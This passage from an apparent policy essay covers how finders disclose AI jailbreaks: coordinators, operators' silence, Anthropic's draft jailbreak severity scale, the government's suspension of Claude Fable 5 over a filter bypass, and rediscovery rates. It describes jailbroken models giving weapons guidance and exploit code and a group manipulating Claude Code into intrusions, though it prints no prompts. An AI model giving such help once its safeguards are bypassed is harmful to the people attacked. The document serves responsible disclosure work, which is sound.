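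Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose bringing in outside specialists. Carnegie Mellon has an AI incident team, and CERT/CC is part of the university's Software Engineering Institute, a research center sponsored by the US Department of War. The law firm K&L Gates explains in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the government designed such centers to handle sensitive information independently of commercial interests. This makes it more plausible that the institute could arrange a classified review, but CERT/CC does not mention an expert check of the harmful answers in either of its jailbreak notes.

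A coordinator that receives many reports also accumulates jailbreaks that still work. Someone who broke into its systems, or an employee who wanted to sell the jailbreaks, could obtain dozens at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralizing information about flaws creates a target for attackers. They designed FLARE-AI to avoid storing reports centrally and to let finders control where their reports go.

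That protects FLARE-AI itself, but each recipient still gets a copy, so a finder who sends a working prompt to 12 organizations creates 12 places from which it could leak. CERT/CC may also share a report before publication with outside experts, its sponsors, and companies whose products turn out not to have the flaw. A clearinghouse would hold an even larger collection of prompts, since it would need them for grading and for training filters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it would host this material securely, but they don't explain how.

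Finders can limit the risk by sending coordinators and databases a general description and giving the full prompt only to people who need it for testing or repair. CERT/CC's preference for working demonstrations makes this harder. Kuszmar had the same worry when he refused to use Bugcrowd, and he overcame it only after everyone else had failed to help.

### Companies that do not take part

FLARE-AI can deliver a report directly only to an organization that has arranged to receive it or has a working address. A clearinghouse would depend on developers even more, because it would want them to fund bounties and help with the grading scale. The companies that ignore finders now are probably the least likely to join. Companies that do join might threaten to leave if the grades were too harsh.

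Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to engage, but they expect legal and regulatory pressure to give developers more reason to do so over time. Developers would also benefit from hearing about more flaws before anyone used them to cause harm, and from facing fewer surprise publications.

A coordinator doesn't need a company's cooperation to publish. CERT/CC named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X in the Inception note, although none of them had provided a formal statement. A clearinghouse could publish grades for companies that refused to join, as long as it did not rely on them for most of its funding. Cooperation matters more for repairs, because only the operator can change a hosted model.

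### Reporting to a government

On July 14, 2026, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to find and prioritize software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. The Treasury Department hosts it with help from CISA, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Despite the similar name, it differs from what Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose because it handles flaws in ordinary software, including those that AI models discover, and the announcement does not mention jailbreaks.

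Gold Eagle passes selected reports to VINCE for coordinated disclosure, and CISA uses VINCE for its own disclosure program, according to K&L Gates. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore save time by going to VINCE directly. Kuszmar's experience also suggests this, because CISA did not help him when he approached it, but it sponsors CERT/CC's vulnerability notes, including the one about his jailbreak.

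A report to the government may not stay confidential or protect the finder from legal action. Two weeks after Gold Eagle launched, the law firm K&L Gates wrote that officials had not explained what confidentiality rules would apply to it. A 2015 law protects some cyber-threat information that companies share with the federal government, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The firm also warned that the law might not cover a report sent through a university's platform. The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith researchers does not bind the states, and a later administration could withdraw it.

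A coordinator may also pass information to the government. CERT/CC's policy allows it to inform sponsors before publication, and K&L Gates notes that centers like the Software Engineering Institute must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsoring agency. Some finders will be glad that defense officials may learn of a jailbreak involving chemical weapons, but others, particularly outside the United States, may not want to give a working method to a foreign military.

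Governments also have powers that no coordinator has, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak showed. This is a reason for caution about notifying an agency if the finder wants only a quiet repair.

A finder should not attach sexual images of children, real or AI-generated, to a report to a company or coordinator, because possessing or sending them can be a crime even for someone trying to report a broken filter. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to stop such reports and direct the finder to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety experts they consulted suggested sending the evidence only to those authorities and filing a separate report that identifies the model but omits the images and prompts.

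## Why AI operators do not respond

Even a finder with a fixed deadline has reason to ask why a company is not responding, because waiting is only worthwhile if someone is using the time to prepare a fix.

The operator may have neglected the report. More time then only prolongs the exposure, so the finder should keep to the original publication date. Or the operator may have read the report and decided, without telling the finder, that it did not describe a security problem. A long embargo then achieves little, because no repair is coming. But a dangerous prompt would also keep working after publication, which is a good reason to leave it out. The report may also have gone to people who could do nothing with it, in which case the finder has reason to restart the countdown on the day it reaches someone who can act.

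Companies rarely explain a particular silence. Most of the evidence comes from their published rules and from finders' own accounts.

### What the published policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, from the makers of large models to companies that sell AI applications or training tools. They took the vendors from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and the standard file that lists where to report a website's security problems, and found 168 policies. Where a policy mentioned AI, they also traced its earlier versions through web archives.

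Ninety-six of the 264 vendors (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find, not even a security email address. Forty-eight (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Only 11 mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them, which is the 27% the study gives for jailbreaking. Those three are about 6% of the 48 vendors whose policies address AI.

Most companies without a reporting channel are ones that few jailbreakers would test. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had none, compared with 8% of model providers. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a leading chatbot can nearly always write to its maker, but it is hard to know which address handles jailbreaks. FLARE-AI, the shared reporting form, suggests recipients for this reason. When an application is built on another company's model, the application's maker may receive a report about a flaw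 that only the model's developer can fix. Piao and colleagues advise application makers to forward these reports or to say whose models they use.

The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers how to report AI problems. Eight of them, including OpenAI, exclude AI issues from their formal programs but offer another route, such as an online form, with no reward. Of the 103 "restrictive" vendors, nearly all had no reporting channel, and a few refused AI reports outright. "Restrictive" is a little harsh for a young company that has not yet written a policy.

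The remaining 115 vendors were "silent", meaning that their policies do not mention AI, but they may still answer reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is in this group and has fixed AI flaws. Piao and colleagues show how easily a jailbreak report can go astray, but not how often this happens, because they did not measure how often vendors reply. Their data end in August 2025.

### The report to SpaceXAI

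Rich Barton-Cooper seems to have used the right address when he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025. In its bounty terms, the company told researchers to send "model issues" to a separate safety address, and Barton-Cooper writes, with Gleave, that he used it. A security contact file from xAI, valid until June 2026, lists the same address for jailbreaks. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI invites people to report safety problems and promises, "We take every report seriously."

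The automatic reply he received fits several explanations. Somebody may have read the email and seen no need to answer, a spam filter may have caught it, or nobody may have been reading the mailbox. If somebody decided not to answer, it is strange that they didn't explain why, because the evidence included guidance on building a chemical weapon. If nobody was reading the mailbox, the company had neglected the whole channel.

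A lawsuit offers some support for neglect as an explanation. Devin Kim, a former engineer at the company, alleges that it fired him for raising safety concerns and did not make safety a priority while developing Grok, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch story. The company had not commented when the story appeared. Kim left in September 2025, the month before Barton-Cooper sent the email, so he cannot have seen what happened to it, even if his allegations are all true.

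Barton-Cooper and Gleave made the episode public on August 3, 2026, but did not publish the method. By then about 300 days had passed, two and a half times the longest deadline that VulnCheck or the Zero Day Initiative gives a software vendor.

### A researcher's account of 94 days at Anthropic

A researcher who posts on GitHub as AIM-Nelson (2026) describes a more complicated case. This is one person's account, and Anthropic appears to have made no public statement about it.

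AIM-Nelson says that on February 17, 2026, Anthropic received a report of a flaw that let several Claude models produce prohibited material, including sexual content involving children and information about weapons. Over the next 94 days the researcher tried six channels at Anthropic and eight US regulatory and oversight bodies. Anthropic's only human replies came on February 27, sixteen minutes apart, from one member of its safeguards staff. In the first, the staff member treated the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions". In the second, they passed it to an unnamed security team, and nothing of substance followed. HackerOne dismissed both of the researcher's reports. In April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which AIM-Nelson says had the same flaw.

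These details fit more than one explanation. The first reply reads as though someone had filed the report as ordinary customer feedback, and the second reads like an attempt to correct that. HackerOne's dismissals may have simply followed the rules, because Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excluded "content issues with model prompts and responses" and asked for jailbreak reports at a separate address. But AIM-Nelson also says that nobody ever replied from another address, the one Anthropic's automatic replies gave for model safety issues. If so, the researcher got no response there despite following the company's directions.

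AIM-Nelson accuses Anthropic of breaking its promise to acknowledge reports within three business days. That promise is in the policy that excluded content issues, so it may not have applied to this report. The researcher also judges Anthropic by its coordinated disclosure policy, which the company wrote for flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic may therefore have broken none of its written commitments, but if so, it had promised very little to someone reporting a jailbreak.

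Outsiders cannot tell how serious the flaw was, because AIM-Nelson offers verification only to Anthropic and regulators. That restriction is sensible given the material, but it leaves everyone else with only a record of correspondence, which could be accurate even if Anthropic had good grounds for rejecting the technical claim.

### Reasons operators give

Google has explained its position more fully than most operators. In October 2025 it opened a bounty program for flaws in its AI products that excluded jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, told researchers to report unsafe content through the feedback tools inside each product. These tools record the model version and the conversation's context, which Google's safety teams use to diagnose the behavior and, over the longer term, retrain the model. Google also said it designed its bounties to attract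 security and abuse reports and reward them quickly, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

This makes sense for a single bad answer. An engineer who wants to know why Gemini gave a teenager dangerous diet advice needs the exact model and the preceding conversation, and an emailed screenshot has neither. It works much less well for a universal jailbreak, because the important information is the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools and found no way to describe a universal jailbreak. They could mark a response as unsafe but got no receipt. A separate form for unlawful content had a warning that submitting it did not guarantee any action.

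The feedback button does not produce replies, so a finder who uses it and gets no response can infer nothing from the silence. Google's published rules exclude jailbreaks as a class from its bounty program, but they do not show whether anyone has looked at a particular one.

Google's managers have also admitted to past "confusion" about how the company handled AI abuse reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Some earlier reports may well have gone to the wrong team.

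Piao and colleagues collected reasons from other companies' policies. Eight vendors excluded certain AI problems because the finder could not show enough impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because such problems were hard to reproduce. OpenAI wrote that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that "can be fixed directly". Google added in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Security teams mostly worry about one customer attacking another, so this is a natural test for them, but it leaves out the people a user might harm with weapons instructions.

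Companies and finders also disagree about severity. OpenAI excludes general bypasses of its content policy from its public safety bounty unless they have a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a clear remedy. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful answers that people could already find online. These thresholds are reasonable, because a chatbot that swears on request or repeats information available in a library does not need an urgent repair.

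Even a well-connected testing group such as Gleave's FAR.AI runs into this disagreement. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen to its findings but dispute how serious they are, set their own timetables for fixes, and do not guarantee that they will act. These developers do reply, however. A low opinion of a report explains why a company would refuse to fix something, but not why it would not reply, since it could refuse in one sentence.

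The volume of reports is a better explanation. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) described AI-generated vulnerability reports as a growing problem across the industry, serious enough that the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared program, had temporarily stopped taking submissions. xAI's contact file excludes speculative claims, unchecked output from automated tools, and reports whose only evidence is a video.

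These examples concern ordinary software. AI operators probably receive even more poor reports, since reporting a jailbreak takes little technical skill, but there are no public figures to confirm this. An overworked team may take weeks to reach a good report, or lose it among hundreds of bad ones. A finder who suspects this has a reason to send a short, reproducible report and a reminder, and perhaps to allow a little more time. Even an overworked team can acknowledge a report, though, because software can issue a case number without anyone reading it.

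### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages replies

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some silence may be deliberate. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier with a dated warning that the company acknowledged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a developer has a perverse incentive to leave a jailbreak report unanswered.

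The evidence offered that companies worry about liability is their response to SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm traceable to their most advanced models. OpenAI testified for the bill in April 2026 and backed away after public criticism, while Anthropic lobbied against it. The episode shows that liability matters to these companies, but not that anyone ignored a report because of it. Direct evidence of that would be hard to get, since a company avoiding written records would be unlikely to write down its reason.

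Plaintiffs do use warnings against companies. On December 1, 2026, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* reported that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the companies had ignored warnings from staff. Because the state is complaining that the companies ignored the warnings, leaving a warning unanswered isn't safe either, though a cautious lawyer might still respond to the case by discouraging written warnings.

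Silence protects a company even less when the warning comes from outside. Barton-Cooper kept his email and the automatic reply, so a dated record exists whatever SpaceXAI does. By not answering, the company gave up the chance to add to that record that it had investigated, or that it had found the claim exaggerated. Fear of liability probably explains short, guarded replies better than it explains silence, because a company admits almost nothing by giving a case number and promising a review.

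If the fear plays a part, a private reminder is unlikely to help, and the finder has little reason to extend the deadline. A company that wanted to avoid a record could also steer finders toward bounties that require them to keep their findings confidential.

### What a company needs before it invites reports

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered the problem from the company's side in *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post about programs that invite the public to report ways around AI safeguards, with or without a reward. AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to judge a large public contest for attacking AI agents, and the advice draws partly on that experience.

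The two agencies welcomed such programs but did not think every company was ready for one. A developer first needs mature security management and an established process for handling disclosures. Without these, it might mishandle reported bypasses, according to Rowe in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* adds the agencies' warning that sorting and managing the reports can take considerable effort.

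They also recommended a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. A company should do its own review and address known weaknesses before it opens the program, which would spare its staff hundreds of reports of the same trick. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing them.

Each of these measures would reduce a finder's uncertainty. With a clear scope, finders would know in advance which reports the operator does not accept. With a reference number, AIM-Nelson could have asked the unnamed security team about a specific case, and Barton-Cooper would at least have known that his report was in a queue. The agencies left other questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where customers will use the model, and how public such programs should be.

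Piao and colleagues ask for less, wanting every vendor without a channel to publish at least an email address. For a small company, the two pieces of advice conflict, since an unmonitored address gives finders false confidence. But finders will contact the company whether or not it invites them to, so the address is still worth having. Beside the address, the company should say whether it handles jailbreaks and how soon it expects to reply. In the study, 65% of the policies that mention AI included some commitment about response times, compared with 31% of those that do not.

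### Telling one kind of silence from another

A finder can't see inside the company but can usually narrow down why it hasn't responded. The first thing to check is the company's policy, since a jailbreak report sent to a program that excludes jailbreaks probably went unanswered for that reason alone. The table lists other signs.

| What the finder sees | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
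| An automatic reply without a case number, or a reply that treats a detailed report as customer feedback | The report is at the wrong desk | Resend it to the address named for jailbreaks, or ask a coordinator to make contact |
| A bounty platform closes the report as out of scope | The company has excluded this kind of problem, perhaps without assessing the report | Ask whether anyone on the safety team has reviewed it |
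| Staff ask for logs or further examples, then go quiet | Someone is investigating or preparing a fix | Ask when to expect the next update |
| The right address has the report, the company's stated response time has passed, and reminders by two routes bring nothing | Neglect, or a decision not to answer | Send a final notice with the publication date |

A new model may still have a reported flaw because the developer had finished most of the training before the report arrived, so the flaw alone does not prove neglect. This may be the case with Opus 4.7, which came out 58 days after AIM-Nelson's first message.

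An operator's prompt answer to someone else can help explain why it did not respond to the finder. OpenAI responded to the BBC about Mindgard's findings, and to CERT/CC about Time Bandit, after the finders' own attempts had failed. In both cases the company was able to reply, and the way the finder had contacted it was probably part of the problem. Trying a coordinator therefore tests whether the report went to the wrong place and gives the company another chance to respond.

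The finder can also make the reminder easier to answer by asking a yes-or-no question, such as "Have you decided that this is out of scope?" If the operator says yes, the finder knows that there is no fix to wait for. "Any news?" is harder to answer because someone has to look up the case and write an account of it.

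## How much publication helps people who want to misuse a system

Publishing a jailbreak that the operator won't fix increases misuse only if it gives people help they could not otherwise get. That depends on what the jailbreak makes the model do, whether other tools already do the same, and how soon misusers would have found their own way past the safeguard. Shevlane and Dafoe asked similar questions about AI research in general. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a way to score jailbreaks on such questions.

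### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, still an early draft, covers jailbreaks that get a model to help with computer attacks. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
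| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

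The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The grader may raise the final level, for instance when the operator cannot quickly block the technique, but may not lower it.

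Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak's output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes days of careful prompting can still produce something a professional would value. If only some of its answers work, the capability gain is lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the ones that work.

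*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbroke a model that month and the model found the flaw when no other tool could. That jailbreak would be severe because it would have given attackers a new way into many systems. A jailbreak that produced essentially the same output today would be CJS-0, since every scanner already detects the flaw.

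Log4Shell also became less useful to attackers because defenders could patch it, which nobody can do for a nerve agent. A low capability gain means publishing the jailbreak adds little danger, though the information itself may still be very dangerous.

### What publication changes

Publication directly raises discoverability. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and gets the highest score once the finder posts it in full. The other three scores don't change, so they determine how much danger publication adds.

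If the capability gain is zero, publication makes no difference to the level. Otherwise, publication matters more for jailbreaks that were already serious. Suppose, for illustration, that each level is five times as dangerous as the last and that publication raises a jailbreak by one level. Going from CJS-1 to CJS-2 raises the danger from 5 units to 25, an increase of 20. Going from CJS-3 to CJS-4 raises it from 125 to 625, an increase of 500, which is 25 times as large.

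Before setting a deadline, a finder can ask what someone who had the jailbreak could do that they cannot do now, leaving aside how easily they could discover it. If it would help them very little, publishing on a fixed date carries little risk, even if the operator has done nothing. If the jailbreak gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack on the first try, the finder has good reason to leave out the prompt. A general description raises discoverability less than publishing the prompt would.

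These scores change during an embargo. Waiting can reduce misuse uplift even if the operator never fixes the jailbreak, because once other widely available models catch up, attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the same jailbreak may work on the operator's next model, which could give attackers much more help. A finder who has waited several months should check both before publishing.

Because the scores are added, a jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use can get a high total even if it helps an attacker only slightly, and a secret one that helps a great deal may score no higher. The rule about zero capability gain catches only the most extreme cases. Finders should look at the capability gain separately and not rely on the total.

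### A company grading its own models

Anthropic intends to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks of its own models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares this to software vendors scoring their own vulnerabilities, as some do. Its writer would prefer that an industry body run the scale, such as OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks. OWASP is already working on a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the writer is a founding member of that project.

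Graders may not lower a level once they have calculated it, so Anthropic cannot overrule an embarrassing total afterward. It has more discretion in scoring capability gain, where a zero alone decides the result. That score depends on which other models Anthropic tests and how closely their output has to match. An outside finder could check the score only by running the same comparison.

Resilient Cyber also draws a lesson from CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale security teams have used to rate software flaws for nearly two decades. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be in theory and does not account for whether attackers are using it or what the affected system can reach. CISA no longer bases the US government's repair deadlines on it. Jailbreaks raise the same problem because a jailbreak that works on a customer service chatbot is far more dangerous when the same model controls a company's servers.

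### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute with the US government over how serious one jailbreak was. On June 9, 2026, the company released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5, which had strong filters, went to the public. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

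Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon got past Fable 5's filters. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that other companies' models worried him too. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials about Fable. Fortune (2026) reports that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the contact may have been less accidental than it appears.

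At about 1 p.m. on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Late that afternoon, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked all users. By about 10 p.m., Fable 5 was offline, less than four days after its launch.

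Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the vulnerabilities were minor, previously known, and possible for other public models to find without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, thought the output was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire.

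David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, disagreed, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor, Tom's Hardware reported. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none surpassed Mythos's level.

Anthropic and the security experts compared the output Amazon had obtained with what other models produced, which is how the CJS scale measures capability gain. But the government was also concerned about what the model could do if someone found a wider bypass of its filters. A narrow jailbreak is some evidence that the filters can fail, but it does not show that a wider one exists.

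Later tests supported Anthropic on the first comparison. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outside security experts had also written to the administration that other leading models had the same problem. The jailbreak would therefore probably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. The company wrote that scale just after arguing that this jailbreak was not serious, which is a reason to have someone else apply it.

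The government also ran its own tests. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models, found Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but still wanted this technique blocked.

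The new filter that Anthropic trained to block it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the new filter may have satisfied the government without hindering attackers much.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

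### Reporting a jailbreak to a government

Amazon did not publish its method, so it gave the public nothing that would help an attacker. Yet its report had a greater effect than most publications could have. A finder who reports a jailbreak to a government gives up control over what happens next, and ordinary users may lose access to a product because of a flaw that adds little to what attackers can already do. It is unclear whether Jassy expected such an outcome.

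Most finders don't have access to the Treasury Secretary. David Kuszmar got no help from CISA or the FBI with the Time Bandit jailbreak. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the finder's standing from other differences, including how capable the models were. But an agency's reaction, or lack of one, is not a reliable measure of how serious a flaw is.

Finders can reduce the risk of an overreaction by trying the same requests on two or three other models and including the results. This gives officials the comparison that Anthropic and the government argued about for more than two weeks. It also saves the operator from having to run those tests itself before it can answer.

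Anthropic has since promised to notify the government when it identifies significant jailbreaks. A finder who reports one only to Anthropic may therefore also be informing the government. Finders who care about this should ask the company before they report.

Operators also have a new reason to answer jailbreak reports, because a finder they ignore may go to someone who can switch the model off. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. That is one side's account, and Anthropic had little time to act.

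### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The best-known measurements of rediscovery date from 2017 and cover ordinary software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organization, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that their holders had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year.

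Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reported a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*, published the same year. They examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

The two teams counted different things. Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that their holders had kept for their own use, and could count a rediscovery only when it became public. Herr and his coauthors looked for duplicate reports about products that many people examine. Neither team could count attackers who rediscovered a flaw and kept it secret, so both may have underestimated how often flaws are rediscovered.

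For setting deadlines, how soon other people rediscover flaws matters as much as how many they rediscover in a year. In Herr and his coauthors' data on Android, someone else found about 14% of the flaws within 60 days and 20% within 90. So about 6% of the flaws would have been rediscovered during a 90-day embargo but not during a 60-day one.

Both studies predate the use of language models to find flaws. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic each cited rising rediscovery as a reason for shortening their deadlines. Silvanovich wrote that a vulnerability reported today poses a much higher immediate risk than one reported a year earlier. Both teams find and report many flaws, so they are well placed to notice a change. But they gave no new percentages to replace those from 2017, and a finder still cannot calculate how much safer a 30-day embargo is than a 90-day one.

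### How soon misusers would find another jailbreak

There is far less evidence about jailbreaks, and none of it gives a rediscovery rate, which is how often two people find the same one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that some leading models have many universal jailbreaks. By contrast, Anthropic, two governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal one. Both results give some idea of how hard it is to find a jailbreak in a particular model.

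People who want to misuse a system can use any jailbreak that works, so the danger of publishing one depends on how hard it is to find another. If a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, publishing one adds little to the danger, and fixing one removes little of it. If years of combined effort have produced only one, publishing it could add a great deal to the danger, even if nobody would have rediscovered that exact method.

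In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber explains. There will therefore always be another jailbreak to find, but the proof does not establish how long finding it will take. It could take an afternoon for one model and several months for another.

The finder's own experience gives some indication of how much publication would help people who want to misuse the system. Someone who got past a filter in an afternoon with techniques from public forums should assume that others soon will, though a skilled finder may underestimate how hard the work would be for somebody else.

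Companies that run bounty programs could provide better evidence, since they can tell when two people submit the same jailbreak. If OpenAI and Anthropic published the share of duplicates and the usual time between them, finders would have a rough equivalent of the 2017 figures. The data would come from people who enter bounties rather than people who want to misuse a model, but the Chrome bug reports had the same limitation.

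### Whether published jailbreaks lead to misuse

People use jailbreaks to cause harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports about Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals, but they do not say whether either group copied its jailbreaks from published work, bought them or developed them itself. The reports are therefore a reason to take misuse seriously, but they do not show how much publication contributed to it.

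Anthropic's own investigations leave the same question open. Anthropic sorted the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 by the standard categories security teams use for attackers' methods. Those categories describe what an attacker does to a target, so they don't show where a jailbreak came from. In a separate case, which Anthropic says it disrupted in November 2025, a state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into targets around the world. Such a group can probably devise its own way past a safeguard.

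According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor cited one source as saying that the White House had acted in the Fable 5 dispute partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos, the less restricted model. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Even if the suspicion was correct, access to Mythos is not evidence that anyone had used a published jailbreak of Fable 5.

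To show that publication caused misuse, an investigator would need to see people start using a method after it was published and get harmful help they had not been getting before. Only operators could easily check this. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days to study jailbreaks, which would be long enough to compare the weeks before and after a publication. OpenAI may have had a similar opportunity in early 2025, when CERT/CC described Time Bandit in general terms while it still worked. Until operators release such comparisons, finders have to rely mainly on reasoning about who would use a jailbreak and for what.

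Anthropic's study of banned accounts found that the most dangerous users now stood out for the systems they built around a model, which let it carry out one stage of an attack after another, rather than for their technical skill. A copied prompt does not supply such a system, so publishing a jailbreak may add less to serious cyberattacks than its apparent severity suggests. Someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate needs only one working prompt, and is much less likely than those attackers to find it without help.

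## Whether a deadline gets a safeguard fixed

Supporters of deadlines accept some risk of misuse because they expect deadlines to get flaws fixed. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether this happens in software, but only a few cases involving AI safeguards. Some safeguards also can't be fully repaired, however long the finder waits.

### How vendors respond to publication

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how publication affects the speed at which vendors patch their software. They combined records from CERT/CC, which gave vendors 45 days before publishing, with records from SecurityFocus, which often published at once. They estimated that publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has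 a 1% chance each day of patching a flaw that is still secret, the patch will take 100 days on average. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, the average falls to 40 days.

Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish, so the published and unpublished flaws may have differed in other ways. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyzed data from the study. In the raw figures, published flaws stayed unpatched longer than secret ones. The blogger suggested that this was because finders tend to keep the most severe flaws private and vendors fix those first.

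After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer. But the post's statistical output seems to show that they came sooner, because the model estimates the chance of a patch arriving and the figure for private reporting is positive. For a flaw of average severity, the output implies that private reports led to faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The blogger called the model's fit very poor, so the analysis doesn't refute Arora and colleagues, but it suggests that the result depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts the data.

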